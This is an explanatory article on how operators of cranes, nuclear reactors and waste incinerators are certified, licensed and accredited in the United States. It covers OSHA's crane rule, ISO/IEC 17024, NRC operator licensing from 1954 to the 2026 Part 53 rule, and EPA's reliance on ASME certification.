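# Mandated Credentials and Accreditation for Operators of High-Risk Technical Systems

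## What is an operator credential, and who vouches for it?

An operator credential is a formal record that a named person may run a particular kind of technical system, or has shown the competence to run it. The operator is the person whose actions or decisions directly control the system while it runs. Governments require credentials for people who run reactors, cranes, airliners and many other machines, for two main reasons. First, operators' mistakes can kill people who had no part in choosing them, such as a passer-by under a crane's load. Second, those people, along with most customers and courts, have no good way to tell whether an operator is competent. *Certification of Forensic Science Practitioners* (2016), a statement by the National Commission on Forensic Science, a US advisory body, makes the second point about crime laboratories, saying that certification gives the public and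 the courts a way to identify practitioners who have met set requirements.

### The chain behind one card

The operator of a mobile crane on an American building site may carry a card from CCO, the National Commission for the Certification of Crane Operators. The card alone is little proof of certification, because CCO can change the operator's entry in its online register long after printing the card. CCO tells employers not to accept photocopies of the card or printouts from the register. Anyone checking a certification has to look up the operator's current entry online, using the certification number, the seven-digit candidate ID or, on cards issued since 2022, a QR code.

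*Operator training, certification, and evaluation*, the federal crane rule of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), makes employers responsible for ensuring that each operator is trained, certified or licensed, and evaluated before working unsupervised. OSHA accepts a licence from a state or local government, a certification from an accredited testing organisation, such as the CCO card, or a certification issued by the employer and reviewed by an outside auditor. Where a state or city runs a licensing scheme that meets OSHA's criteria, its licence is compulsory.

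To get certified, an operator takes a written test and a practical one. The written test has to cover load calculations, ground conditions and the response to contact with a power line, among other things. The practical test covers the inspection at the start of a shift, manoeuvring and safe shut-down. An examiner scores the candidate's performance, but CCO, the certification body, decides whether to certify the candidate.

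The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits CCO. CCO (2023) reports that ANAB requires a yearly account of how CCO's programmes perform and continues the accreditation only if CCO meets every requirement. *Third five-year review is testimony to CCO certification integrity* (NCCCO, 2018), published under CCO's older abbreviation, describes a review in which ANAB's team also watched a practical examination. Both accounts come from the certification body, which has an interest in making its accreditation sound demanding, so they are better evidence of what ANAB examines than of how strictly it judges.

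Accreditation also may not cover every certification that an organisation offers. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) for another crane certifier, the National Center for Construction Education and Research in Florida, lists four types of crane, an expiry date and the edition of the standard that ANAB applied. The accreditation would not cover the organisation's certification for any other type of machine. Similarly, CCO's *Third-Party Accreditation* describes most, but not all, of its programmes as accredited.

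On this route, OSHA relies on the accreditor's finding that the tests meet industry-recognised criteria. No government official examines the operator or has to inspect the tests.

### Certified, but not qualified

People often use several of these terms interchangeably. A licence is legal permission to do the work, and working without one is an offence. A certification is a body's formal finding, after assessment, that a person meets a stated standard of competence. It is normally valid for a limited time. Certification is not legally required by default, but if a government makes it compulsory, it works much like a licence, even though a private body may issue it.

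A certificate of training is weaker than either. It shows that someone completed a course, but not necessarily that they can do the job. Under the National Commission on Forensic Science's definition, it has no renewal requirement and cannot be revoked. Accreditors also assess course providers under a separate American standard, ANSI/ASTM E2659, and ANAB (2025) gave providers a year to move to the 2024 edition. Completing an accredited provider's course still does not make someone certified. Strictly speaking, an individual such as a crane operator cannot be accredited, because accreditation is an outside body's finding that a certification body or training programme is competent and impartial.

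Employer qualification is a separate finding, and it matters most on site. Certification bodies test people on a type of crane, or on a type and capacity. A site needs somebody who can handle a particular crane, with its boom length, counterweight, attachments and software, and do the lifts the job involves. OSHA leaves that judgement to the employer, whose evaluator must watch the operator demonstrate the necessary skill and record the machine's make, model and configuration.

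Under OSHA's rule, a certificate alone does not make a crane operator qualified. Suppose an operator certified for crawler cranes has spent ten years lifting steel in open yards, and a new employer wants him to use a crawler crane with a luffing jib to lower loads into places he cannot see from the cab. His certification carries over from his last job, but he is not qualified to make the lift until the new employer has evaluated him on that set-up. The Hawaii Hoisting Machine Operators Advisory Board, which certifies operators in that state, also says that certification sets a minimum and that federal law makes the employer responsible for the rest.

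If no accredited body offers an examination for a type of crane, OSHA accepts a certification for the most similar type that has one. An operator can then satisfy the certification requirement for a machine on which no certification body has tested him, leaving his employer's evaluation as the only check of his competence on it. That evaluation is also the least independent of the checks an operator goes through, because the evaluator works for the employer, who has a schedule to keep. OSHA requires a written record of the evaluation at the worksite but no outside review.

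ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the current international standard for bodies that certify people, defines "qualification" as demonstrated education, training or work experience. An operator can meet this definition and still not be qualified in OSHA's sense.

### Who does what

Every credential needs people or organisations to write the standard of competence, train people to meet it, examine them, issue the credential, vouch for the issuer, and withdraw the credential from people who should no longer hold it. One organisation can do nearly all of this, or several can divide it. The organisation that writes and maintains a certification's rules is called the scheme owner. Under ISO's definition, the scheme owner can be the certification body itself, a government authority or another body.

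The table lists the three routes in the American crane rule alongside a fourth arrangement, the vendor-only credential. This is a required credential that only the system's maker or supplier can issue and that no outside body accredits or approves.

| Function | State licence | Accredited certification | Audited employer programme | Vendor-only credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Government, above a federal minimum | Scheme owner, above a federal minimum | Employer, above a federal minimum | Vendor |
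| Training | Employer or outside school | Employer or outside school; the certification body too, with safeguards | Employer | Vendor |
| Examining | Licensing office | Certification body | Employer, with tests that an accredited body wrote or an auditor approved | Vendor |
| Issuing | Licensing office | Certification body | Employer | Vendor |
| Vouching for the issuer | Government authority above the licensing office | Accreditor | Independent auditor | Nobody |
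| Withdrawing | Licensing office | Certification body | Employer | Vendor |

An audited employer programme gives one organisation almost as much control as a vendor-only credential does, but its auditor must not be an employee. If the auditor finds a significant deficiency, the employer cannot qualify any operators until the auditor confirms that it has been corrected. A vendor-only credential has no such auditor, and the company that judges the operators also sells the machine. The drawback of the employer programme for operators is that their certification lapses when they leave that employer.

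### What a certification body has to show

ISO/IEC 17024 is the standard accreditors use to judge bodies that certify people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish it jointly. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the full draft of the current edition, sets out the requirements clause by clause. The published text keeps nearly all of the draft's headings, but the wording of some clauses may differ.

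The work begins with a job-task analysis (the draft's term is "job or practice analysis"), a systematic study of what the job requires. The certification body must identify the tks that successful performance requires and the competence each task needs, and then confirm that the examination matches them. Experts in the work and interested parties, including employers and certified people, must take part under a structure in which no single interest predominates. The body will struggle to defend an examination question that corresponds to no task in the analysis.

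The examination must be valid, reliable and fair. The draft defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what it is meant to measure, reliability as the extent to which scores stay consistent across times, places, versions of the test and examiners, and fairness as an equal opportunity for success. The certification body must monitor its examiners and recheck each examination at intervals, for instance by collecting statistics on results. Useful statistics require enough candidates, which may partly explain why, as the National Commission on Forensic Science reports, certifiers find it difficult to build a programme for fewer than about fifty practitioners.

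The standard is less strict about training than its reputation suggests. A certification body may also sell courses, although the draft treats this as a threat to impartiality that the body has to control. The body may not suggest that its own course makes certification easier or cheaper, or require that course where an equivalent exists elsewhere. A trainer may examine their own trainee if the body can show how it manages the conflict of interest. Anastasopoulos (2026), in *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons*, a set of slides from an American accreditor, describes the separation of trainer and examiner as "evidence-based, not rule-based". However, whoever makes the final decision to certify must not have trained or examined the candidate. Otherwise, much depends on how closely the accreditor examines the evidence.

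Certification must also be renewed periodically. The draft sets no universal interval, but the certification body must justify the one it chooses, based on factors such as the pace of technical change and the risk that an incompetent person would pose. Operators cannot renew just by signing a statement that they are still competent. The body needs procedures for suspending and withdrawing certification, and enforceable agreements that require people to stop claiming a status they have lost. The law or the employer decides whether they must also stop working. Candidates can appeal, and someone who had no part in the original decision must make or approve the ruling.

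None of this determines how demanding the requirements are. The Commission compared three forensic certification bodies that shared an accreditor and found that only two required a degree and only two retested people later. ISO/IEC 17024 allows the same variation because it governs how a body develops its requirements but leaves their strictness to each scheme.

### Who checks the accreditor

Accreditors have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, which covers their competence, consistency and impartiality. ISO confirmed the current edition (ISO, 2017) in 2023. According to the summary in The Cyber AB's *ISO/IEC 17011*, an accreditor must be independent of the bodies it assesses and must reassess them regularly, and it normally does not distribute profits.

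Accreditors evaluate one another, and no higher authority accredits them. ANSI's *Overview of ISO/IEC 17011* describes ISO/IEC 17011 as the requirements document for these peer evaluations. Since 1 January 2026, a single international body, the Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI), has managed the arrangements under which accreditors recognise each other's work. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, it took over the work of the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. The crane operator's card therefore ultimately depends on accreditors' judgement of one another. They know the work better than any outsider would, and a scandal at one would hurt the rest, but they also have little to gain from finding fault with one another.

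### The 2026 revision

ISO/IEC 17024 is moving from its 2012 edition to a third edition, which ISO (2026) lists as published in March 2026. Much of the revision aligns terms and structure with related standards. The substantive additions concern certification bodies' own use of artificial intelligence, for instance to score tests or monitor candidates remotely. The draft requires a body that uses AI in this way to keep it under human oversight, check its results with subject experts and tell candidates when they are dealing with it. The revision does not create a certification for people who operate AI systems.

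Certification bodies have three years to move to the new edition of ISO/IEC 17024. Accreditation to the 2012 edition loses international recognition after 27 March 2029 according to IAS (2026), the policy of one American accreditor, and after 31 March according to PJLA (2026), the policy of another. IAS stopped taking applications under the old edition on 1 September 2026, while PJLA will take them until the end of 2027. For now, "accredited to ISO/IEC 17024" can refer to either edition, and readers have to check the certificate to see which one applies. The certificate ANAB issued to the crane certifier in Florida names the 2012 edition and expires on 8 December 2028, less than four months before that edition loses recognition.

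## How are nuclear reactor operators licensed?

In the United States, a person who works the controls of a commercial nuclear reactor normally needs a personal licence from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC issues these licences in two grades, operator and senior operator, under Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The company that runs the plant holds a separate licence for the plant, and "licensee" in NRC documents usually means the company.

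A government examiner tests reactor operators, whereas a crane operator's certification can rest entirely on private bodies that meet ISO/IEC 17024 and its companion standards. The government leaves reactor operators' training to the company, and an industry-run institute accredits it. Регulators, Congress, the industry and the courts have argued since 1954 over how much of the judging each should do. In 2026 the NRC gave companies more of that role for one class of reactor.

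### The steps to a licence

Candidates apply for an NRC license through an employer, which selects and trains them. According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing History (1954–1994)*, the Commission (the board that heads the agency) set minimum experience requirements in June 1984. Operators needed one year of experience, which did not have to be in a power plant, and senior operators needed two.

The Commission considered requiring a degree as well. In 1981 Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wanted a bachelor's degree or its equivalent for senior operators and shift supervisors, and Commissioner John Ahearne wanted degrees for all operators. A panel of six federal personnel experts advised against it. They doubted that many good graduates would want the job, expected able operators without degrees to leave, and saw no sign in similar high-stress occupations that graduates necessarily performed better.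 In 1989 the Commission decided to urge companies to help their operators earn degrees, rather than require degrees.

Candidates also have to pass a medical examination, as they have since the first licensing regulation in 1955.

Candidates then take a written examination. In 1979 the Commission raised the pass mark from 70% overall to 80%, with at least 70% in each section. The NRC bases its questions on catalogues of what operators must know and be able to do, according to *Nuclear Worker Training* (Lochbaum, 2016), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists. At that time the catalogue for pressurised water reactors had nearly 5,100 items, and the one for boiling water reactors nearly 7,000. In one question, candidates had to pick the change that would increase the available net positive suction head of a pump four feet above a reservoir. This is roughly the margin of pressure that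 keeps water from boiling inside the pump. The answer was to lower the pump and its suction pipe by two feet. Lochbaum writes that in earlier decades an examiner might have asked only for the definition or a calculation.

Over a ten-year period, 85 to 89% of candidates passed the written examination, which Lochbaum takes as a sign that it is reasonably challenging. The pass rate is weak evidence of this because companies decide who sits the examination and have good reason to hold back candidates likely to fail, so the rate partly reflects their screening. It also doesn't measure whether the questions cover the right things.

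In the walk-through part of the operating test, candidates show an examiner how they would carry out individual tasks in the control room and around the plant. In the simulator part, they deal with faults as they develop in a full-scale copy of the control room connected to a computer. Before 1979 many companies had no simulator and sent staff to ones run by reactor vendors, where trainees got limited time. By 2016, according to Lochbaum, every American plant had ready access to one. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of slides, reports that examiners now tie grades on the operating test more closely to how much each mistake matters for safety, and that the NRC recently folded its test of general reactor theory into the written examination for each plant.

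### Keeping the licence

A licence lasts six years. Until 1987 it lasted two, and until 1973 operators could renew it without another test by giving evidence that they had worked safely. Renewal without a test was defensible while reactors were small and stopped often, because nearly all operators could take part in a start-up or shutdown within any two-year period. Larger plants run for long stretches without stopping. Their operators get less practice at starting up, shutting down and handling emergencies, so in 1973 the regulator made companies set up requalification programmes.

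Requalification runs in cycles of up to two years, with an operating test every year and a written examination in each cycle. The company gives these tests, and the NRC inspects the programme. Control-room operators typically spend every sixth week in the classroom or on the simulator.

For a few years, the NRC itself re-examined licensed operators. In February 1987 the Commission voted 3–2 to require every operator to pass an NRC-run requalification examination during the six-year license term. The examinations strained the agency's staff, and companies complained that the tests put operators under excessive stress. One shift supervisor said the examination week was worse than a year in Vietnam. Company executives and NRC staff both worried that experienced operators would leave.

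By 1992 the NRC staff wanted to stop routinely examining individual operators. They argued that when operators failed, the cause was often a weakness in the company's training programme rather than in the individual, so the NRC should spend its limited resources on checking programmes. The Commission agreed in January 1994. But the failures the staff cited had come from the NRC's examinations of individuals. Once it stopped giving those routinely, it depended more on results from tests that the companies ran.

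### Congress overrules the regulator

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, did not want to license operators. In May 1954, while Congress was drafting the Atomic Energy Act, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, argued that a plant's owners should train and monitor their own people. Senator John Bricker replied that pulling the wrong lever might be "of interest to the public generally" as well as to the company. The final act required the commission to license operators.

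The agency then kept its requirements to a minimum. Its 1955 regulation required a test and a medical examination and left the rest to plant owners. Harold Price, who directed the regulatory staff, followed the model of pilot licensing. The government would examine competence and health, and management would decide whether a person was reliable and trustworthy. A licence therefore gave no assurance about how its holder would behave on the job.

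By 1975, when the NRC took over, some people inside the field doubted that the examinations measured competence. Forrest Remick, an administrator at Penn State University who had been an operator, a trainer and an examiner, complained that training relied too much on rote learning and prepared people to pass examinations rather than to understand reactors. He was also unsure whether the NRC's examinations fully covered what mattered most for safe operation.

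### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a pressure relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and large volumes of reactor coolant escaped. The emergency cooling systems started as designed, but the operators misread the signs, cut the flow to a trickle, and did not act to cool the core for several hours. By the time anyone recognised the problem and flooded the core, it was damaged beyond repair.

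President Carter's commission of inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. It called the operators' training "greatly deficient" and found that even senior operators did not understand the plant well enough to cope with so confusing a situation. It blamed the company for the training and the NRC for "shallow" and "minimal" training standards.

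The accident supported Bricker's view that operators' competence was a public matter. It also showed that operators could hold a government licence and still be poorly prepared. The law had required licences for 25 years, but the agency issuing them had set its requirements too low.

The NRC responded by raising pass marks, requiring more experience for senior operators and expanding the use of simulators. It required two senior operators on each shift instead of one and added a shift technical adviser with an engineering or science degree (or the equivalent) and special training in accidents. The examination process improved more slowly. In April 1983 the NRC's internal auditors reported that contractors were giving too many of the examinations and that the agency had automatically approved renewals without requalification examinations to avoid a backlog. Senior staff conceded that there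 were problems but thought the auditors had exaggerated them.

### The industry accredits its own training

After the accident, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police the industry. One of its main tasks was to accredit training programmes. According to the NRC's *Training and Qualification*, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board first met at INPO's headquarters in Atlanta in August 1983 and accredited five programmes at Duke Power's Oconee plant. INPO is independent of any single plant, but it belongs to the industry, and each member has an interest in how the public sees the others.

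In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress gave the NRC twelve months to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission guidance" on training for operators and other plant workers. In February 1984, NRC staff proposed a rule that would have required companies to use a systems approach to training, a method the staff took from the Department of Defense.

The method has five steps:

1. Analyse the job systematically to find out what people have to do.
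2. Derive learning objectives that describe how someone should perform after training.
3. Design and deliver the training around those objectives.
4. Test whether trainees have mastered them.
5. Watch how trained people perform at work, and revise the training accordingly.

For a relief valve that sticks open, for example, the job analysis would identify recognising the leak as one of the crew's tasks, and the objective would specify which instruments should show it. Instructors would build a simulator exercise around the fault and assess each crew's response. If crews later missed similar signs in the real control room, the company would change the exercise. The job analysis serves the same purpose as the job-task analysis behind a certification examination, but it shapes the training as well as the test.

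Under this approach, the company works out what its jobs require, and the NRC judges whether the resulting programme is suitable and effective. This fits the training to the plant, but a task the company leaves out of its analysis may never appear in its training or tests.

The industry opposed even this. Eugene Wilkinson, INPO's retiring president, told the Commission that a rule would "end the march to excellence". The industry argued that companies would settle for meeting the NRC's requirements instead of aiming for INPO's higher standard. This is a serious argument about minimum standards in general, although the people making it also stood to avoid a binding rule.

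The Commission largely gave way. In March 1985 it issued a policy statement endorsing INPO's accreditation and promised not to impose new training rules for two years if the industry followed through on accreditation. NRC observers still accompanied INPO's evaluation teams and attended meetings of the accrediting board, and staff audited accredited programmes at eight companies. INPO moved quickly and had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites by early 1986, although 610 were still waiting. Its president, Zack Pate, promised to name publicly any company that missed its deadlines. In November 1988 the NRC declared the arrangement effective and issued a slightly revised policy statement.

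### The court requires a rule

Public Citizen, an advocacy group founded by Ralph Nader, argued that the NRC had offered only advice when Congress had ordered requirements. It petitioned for binding rules in 1986, and the NRC refused. Its first lawsuit failed because of its timing. The group sued again after the 1988 statement, and in April 1990 the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled in its favour. The court held that the NRC had to establish instructional requirements and that "nonmandatory suggestions fail to do this". The Supreme Court declined to hear an industry appeal.

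The court ruled on what the statute required and did not find that INPO's programme was poor. Congress had allowed the NRC to use guidance instead of regulations, but that guidance still had to be binding on companies.

NRC staff drafted a rule in April 1991, and the commissioners unanimously rejected it as "highly prescriptive". A second draft required a systems approach to training but added little to what companies already did. The NRC published the final rule in April 1993, ten years after the act became law. The rule covers categories of plant worker other than licensed operators, who remain under Part 55.

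When the NRC proposed the rule, it concluded that programmes already accredited under the industry's criteria would comply. Public Citizen had therefore won a legal requirement without much change in the training. The requirement still mattered because the NRC could now act against a company for breaking a training rule, where before it could point only to a policy. Lochbaum welcomes the result and thinks better training helped prevent another such accident, but allows that other factors may have helped too.

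### What the examinations missed at Peach Bottom

The NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania on 31 March 1987, six days after publishing its new rule on operators' licences. Operators and shift supervisors there had been sleeping on duty. Investigators found that this had gone on for at least five months, along with video games, magazine reading and rubber-band fights. It was the first time the NRC had closed a plant for operator misconduct.

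An examination can test whether operators know how to respond to an alarm, but not whether they will be awake when it sounds, particularly if their supervisors are asleep too. Price had left this matter to management in 1955, and at Peach Bottom management was the problem. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, called it a breakdown in management control.

In 1984, INPO reported that managers and supervisors at Peach Bottom were unwilling to enforce standards, and its later inspections found little improvement. INPO had diagnosed the plant's underlying weakness better than the NRC had, but the company did little about it until the NRC used its power to close the plant. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that top management was fundamentally to blame, and the board replaced both the president and the chairman. Peach Bottom restarted in March 1989.

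### Accreditation that acted

INPO's system worked better at Three Mile Island in 2004 and 2005. In 2004, a quarter of the control-room crews at the plant's one reactor still running failed a test of whether they could shut it down safely under adverse conditions. That December, the accrediting board put the plant's training on probation. AP's *Three Mile Island plant reaccredited* reports that the owner made 450 changes to its training and corrective-action programmes, and that every crew passed in 2005. The board then renewed the accreditation for four years.

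Probation put pressure on the company, partly because insurers use INPO's plant ratings when they set rates. The episode showed that training can decline even at a plant where everyone remembers why it matters. Union officials blamed staffing cuts, which had reduced the workforce by more than 30% since 1999. The company denied that the cuts had caused the probation, but its spokesman admitted that it had not lined up replacements for instructors who took early retirement.

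Losing accreditation does not automatically put a company in breach of NRC rules, because INPO accredits to what it calls a standard of excellence and the NRC enforces a minimum. Under the procedure in *Training and Qualification*, NRC staff read INPO's report at the plant and decide whether its concerns affect safety. If they find nothing significant, the NRC may take no further action, and its inspection report leaves out the programme's accreditation status. If the NRC does inspect the training, it normally waits until probation has ended. This gives the company time to fix the programme, but the NRC may not examine it closely while it is at its weakest.

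### Generally licensed operators

In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. Under Part 53, operators can be "generally licensed reactor operators" at self-reliant-mitigation facilities, the NRC's term for plants designed to need no human action to mitigate an accident. A general licence covers everyone who meets the regulation's conditions, so these operators do not apply to the NRC individually.

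Under the eCFR rule *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, the company trains and examines these operators. It must use a systems approach to training, and trainees must handle the controls of the plant or a suitable simulator. The NRC must approve the training and examination programmes before the company uses them, and the examinations must be valid and reliable. The company must also let an NRC representative attend the first examination and requalification.

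The company proposes how often operators requalify, since the rule requires only that the interval be appropriate. An operator who fails or does not complete the examination must stop work until they have done any necessary retraining and passed a retake. The company can waive examination requirements where its approved programme allows.

It must also keep copies of the examinations, the operators' answers and the grading so that an NRC inspector can check its judgement. However, it has to keep an operator's records only while that person works at the plant, so an investigator looking into an error by someone who has since left might find no examination papers.

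This is close to the audited employer programme in the American crane rule, except that the regulator takes the auditor's role. It also extends a change the NRC made in 1994, when it handed routine requalification tests to companies and concentrated on their programmes. For this class of plant, the NRC now does the same with the first examination.

### Should the credential depend on the reactor?

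The argument for the new route is that a credential should be as demanding as the operator's role in safety requires. At the old Three Mile Island reactor, safety depended heavily on what the crew did in the first few hours of the accident. If a reactor can shut itself down and stay cool without help, a poorly trained operator has fewer chances to turn a fault into an accident, and federal examiners' limited time is better used elsewhere. Examiner time ran short in the late 1980s, and the NRC's 2026 slides still list efficient use of examiners among its priorities.

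In Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh argues more broadly that the agency wrote its older rules when it knew less about reactors and had weaker tools for analysing their safety, and that Part 53 removes friction that is no longer needed. A draft NRC analysis from 2023 estimated net savings of $53.6 million to $68.2 million for a single applicant. That estimate covers the whole framework, so it doesn't show how much the change in operator licensing would save.

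The main objection is that a reactor that doesn't need its operators' help may still be vulnerable to their mistakes. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically and the operators turned it down. A company seeking the lighter route should therefore have to show both that the plant can manage without its operators and that they cannot disable its safety features by mistake. For a new design, the evidence would come from analysis and testing, with little or no operating history. If the analysis is wrong, the plant will be staffed by operators whom only their employer has examined.

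Employers also have reasons to pass their own staff, since an operator who fails leaves a gap in the shift rota and a replacement takes time to train. In 1984, Gilinsky dissented from the Commission's decision to accept the industry's proposals on shift experience, writing that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

Part 53 answers some of this. A company must get approval for its examination and let the NRC observe. But the NRC can choose not to, and approving a programme on paper is a weaker check than watching people take the test. The lighter route is reasonable for a plant whose design protects it from operator error, provided that the NRC attends often enough to know how strictly the company marks. If the agency rarely sends anyone, the arrangement will come close to what Strauss asked for in 1954.

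### Rules still in draft

The NRC is also revising Part 55 as part of a larger proposal, "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight". *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the proposal would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants and would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff. The public can comment until 9 November 2026, according to *Nuclear Plants Get Minor Paperwork Tweaks* (PRIA, 2026). The existing Part 55 requirements remain in effect until the NRC adopts a final rule.

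An executive order of 23 May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). That period ends only two weeks after comments close.

A separate proposal, Part 57, would create a fast licensing route for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. The NRC released it on 24 April 2026 (Acharya, 2026, *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*) and took comments until 15 June. *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an applicant would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation. The reactor could hold at most 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material.

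The NRC expects some of these reactors to serve remote communities, military bases and disaster areas, and it asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation. A remote operator might never enter the plant, and an autonomous reactor might have nobody at the controls for long periods. In either case, the NRC would have to decide who counts as the operator before deciding who should examine them.

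## What happens when the law relies on private certifiers?

Federal examiners still test most American reactor operators, so the government can change the test directly when something goes wrong. For construction crane and waste incinerator operators, US law usually relies on a credential from a private body. This spares the government from having to examine them, but employers can meet their legal duty only while private bodies stay accredited and keep offering the credential.

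### How crane certification became compulsory

Before 2010, OSHA required construction employers to use crane operators "qualified by training or experience" and let the employers decide who qualified. According to OSHA's *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2018), crane accidents remained a significant cause of deaths and injuries, and the agency set up a committee of employers, crane makers, unions, insurers and others to draft a new rule. The committee met eleven times in 2003 and 2004 and concluded that crane safety would not improve much without operator testing backed by accredited outside bodies. One member organisation trained and tested operators and so stood to gain from compulsory testing, but most later commenters on the proposal also supported it.

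The final rule came out in August 2010. It accepted the state, accredited and employer routes, as well as qualification by the US military, which covers only the military's own personnel. Employers had until 10 November 2014 to comply.

In practice, most employers' only option was to use an accredited testing organisation. OSHA's *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2014), an earlier document with the same title, reports that the vast majority of certified operators went through these organisations. OSHA knew of no audited employer programme in construction. An employer who chose that route would need an auditor certified by an accredited testing organisation, so even this alternative depended on the private certifiers. The programme would also need a first audit within three months and another at least every three years, and an operator's qualification would lapse when they left the employer.

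The accreditor's review of a testing organisation had to cover its written materials, practical examinations, administration, grading, facilities, equipment and staff. OSHA also required the organisation to have procedures for retesting and recertification, and to offer different levels of certification based on crane type and rated lifting capacity.

The capacity requirement was meant to show an operator's next employer which machines the operator's certification covered, because a certification from an accredited body remains valid when the operator changes jobs. An operator who had passed on a 100-ton crane could run a smaller crane of the same type, but not a larger one. During the rulemaking, nobody asked OSHA to drop the requirement.

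### Cards that did not meet the rule

After OSHA published the rule, it learned that two of the four accredited testing organisations were certifying operators by crane type but not capacity, so their certifications did not comply. An operator who held no other certification would have had to stop running cranes on construction sites after 10 November 2014. OSHA's fallback, a certification for the most similar crane, did not help these operators because it applied only to cranes for which no examination existed.

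Both organisations were accredited, but accreditation did not establish that their certifications included what OSHA required. The rule did not require OSHA to approve each certifier's programme before operators began paying for it, so the mismatch became known only when the certifiers and others raised it.

The two organisations argued that the requirement would force them to change their programmes considerably without making anyone safer. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but many employers agreed that capacity was little help in judging whether someone could handle a particular crane. In 2018 OSHA itself concluded that the requirement added a burden with no safety benefit.

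The rule's second defect mattered more for safety. Employers had to make sure that their operators were competent, and train and evaluate those who were not, but that duty was due to end on the day the certification requirement began. A certified operator could then have taken over an unfamiliar tower crane without anyone having to check whether he could run it. At public meetings in April 2013, participants compared certification to a new driver's licence or a learner's permit, and most wanted the employer's duty to continue.

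### Eight years to a working rule

In September 2014, OSHA postponed the certification deadline and extended the employer's duty, both by three years. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, had warned of a shortage of operators. Another commenter pointed out that few tests were available in languages other than English, which kept out some operators who could do the job.

Crane Institute Certification (CIC), one of the certifiers, first opposed any delay. It argued that certification produced better trained and tested operators, and that people would die if OSHA waited. At the hearing in May 2014, it accepted a limited delay so that OSHA could clarify what employers had to do. OSHA thought some other objections were based on the financial harm a delay would do to certain employers and certification companies. This difficulty is predictable when certification is compulsory,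 because a certifier that has prepared for the rule loses business when the regulator relaxes it. Some opponents of the delay also credited certification with all the safety benefits that OSHA expected from the new crane standard, although the agency had never estimated the benefits of certification separately.

To find out how employers judged their crane operators, OSHA conducted more than 40 site visits, calls and meetings between June 2013 and March 2015 with crane users, manufacturers, unions, insurers, certifiers and others. Every company representative it spoke to said they would not let someone run their cranes based on certification alone.

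The International Union of Operating Engineers, which represents crane operators, said the practical test covered only basic operation, such as raising and lowering a load and guiding it through a course. The skills it listed as missing included lifting people, working from a barge, judging the wind, lifting one load with several cranes, and lifting a load the operator cannot see. The union does not oppose certification, since it has a certification programme of its own.

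A more detailed test would not have solved the problem. A 2014 study of crane accidents by HAAG Engineering, which OSHA quotes, estimated that certifiers would need decades to develop examinations for every existing model. Manufacturers release new models every year, and if the law required a certification for each one, nobody could use a new crane until a certifier had written its examination. The study recommended certifying operators by crane type and having employers train and examine them on the particular machine.

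OSHA adopted much the same division. In 2017 it postponed the deadline again, to 10 November 2018, and it published the revised rule one day before that date. The agency dropped the requirement for certification by capacity and made the requirement for a documented employer evaluation permanent. The evaluation requirements took effect in February 2019, eight and a half years after the original rule.

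The revision made the rule less dependent on any one examination by giving more of the judgement back to employers, whose earlier judgement the 2003 committee had found inadequate. But employers now evaluate people who have already passed an independent test, and they must put the result in writing.

### A certifier loses its accreditation

The revised rule still required the testing organisation to be accredited, and in 2019 CIC was not. This suddenly put its operators' cards in doubt, although the operators were no less competent than before.

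OSHA responded with a temporary enforcement policy. It would not penalise employers who had relied in good faith on certifications CIC issued before early December 2019, but it would not accept later certifications until CIC regained accreditation.

This was a sensible compromise. Rejecting every CIC card would have punished operators and employers for something they could not control, while accepting new ones would have made accreditation optional. But the policy did not distinguish between the reasons a certifier might lose its accreditation. Old test results are probably sound if the certifier was only late with paperwork, but if the accreditor found leaked questions or careless examiners, existing cards are as suspect as new ones.

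The policy was only an enforcement decision and did not change the rule, so if another certifier loses its accreditation, the operators it certified will again depend on OSHA's discretion. An employer shown a CIC card today still has to check whether CIC's accreditation covers it, as with a card from any other certifier.

### One certifier for waste incinerators

Many incinerator operators, unlike crane operators, have no other certifier to go to if theirs fails. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires senior operators of plants that burn municipal waste to hold a certification. Where a state has no programme of its own, the only certifier EPA names is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

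John Eppich, a member of the ASME board that certifies these operators, traces the requirement to the industry's early years, when many plants had problems, some caused by the technology and some by the way people ran it (*MWC Plant Operator Certification*, 2020). The resulting public pressure led to federal rules under the Clean Air Act. Those rules now cover 57 large plants with 152 combustion units, each able to burn more than 250 tons of waste a day, according to EPA's *Standards of Performance for New Stationary Sources and Emission Guidelines* (2026).

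The older federal rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for municipal waste combustor operator training and certification*, applies to existing large plants in states without their own approved plan. Each chief facility operator and shift supervisor needs a certification from ASME or, in Connecticut and Maryland, from the state. The plant may not run unless a suitably certified chief operator or supervisor is on duty. If that person must leave during a shift, a control-room operator with a provisional certification can stand in.

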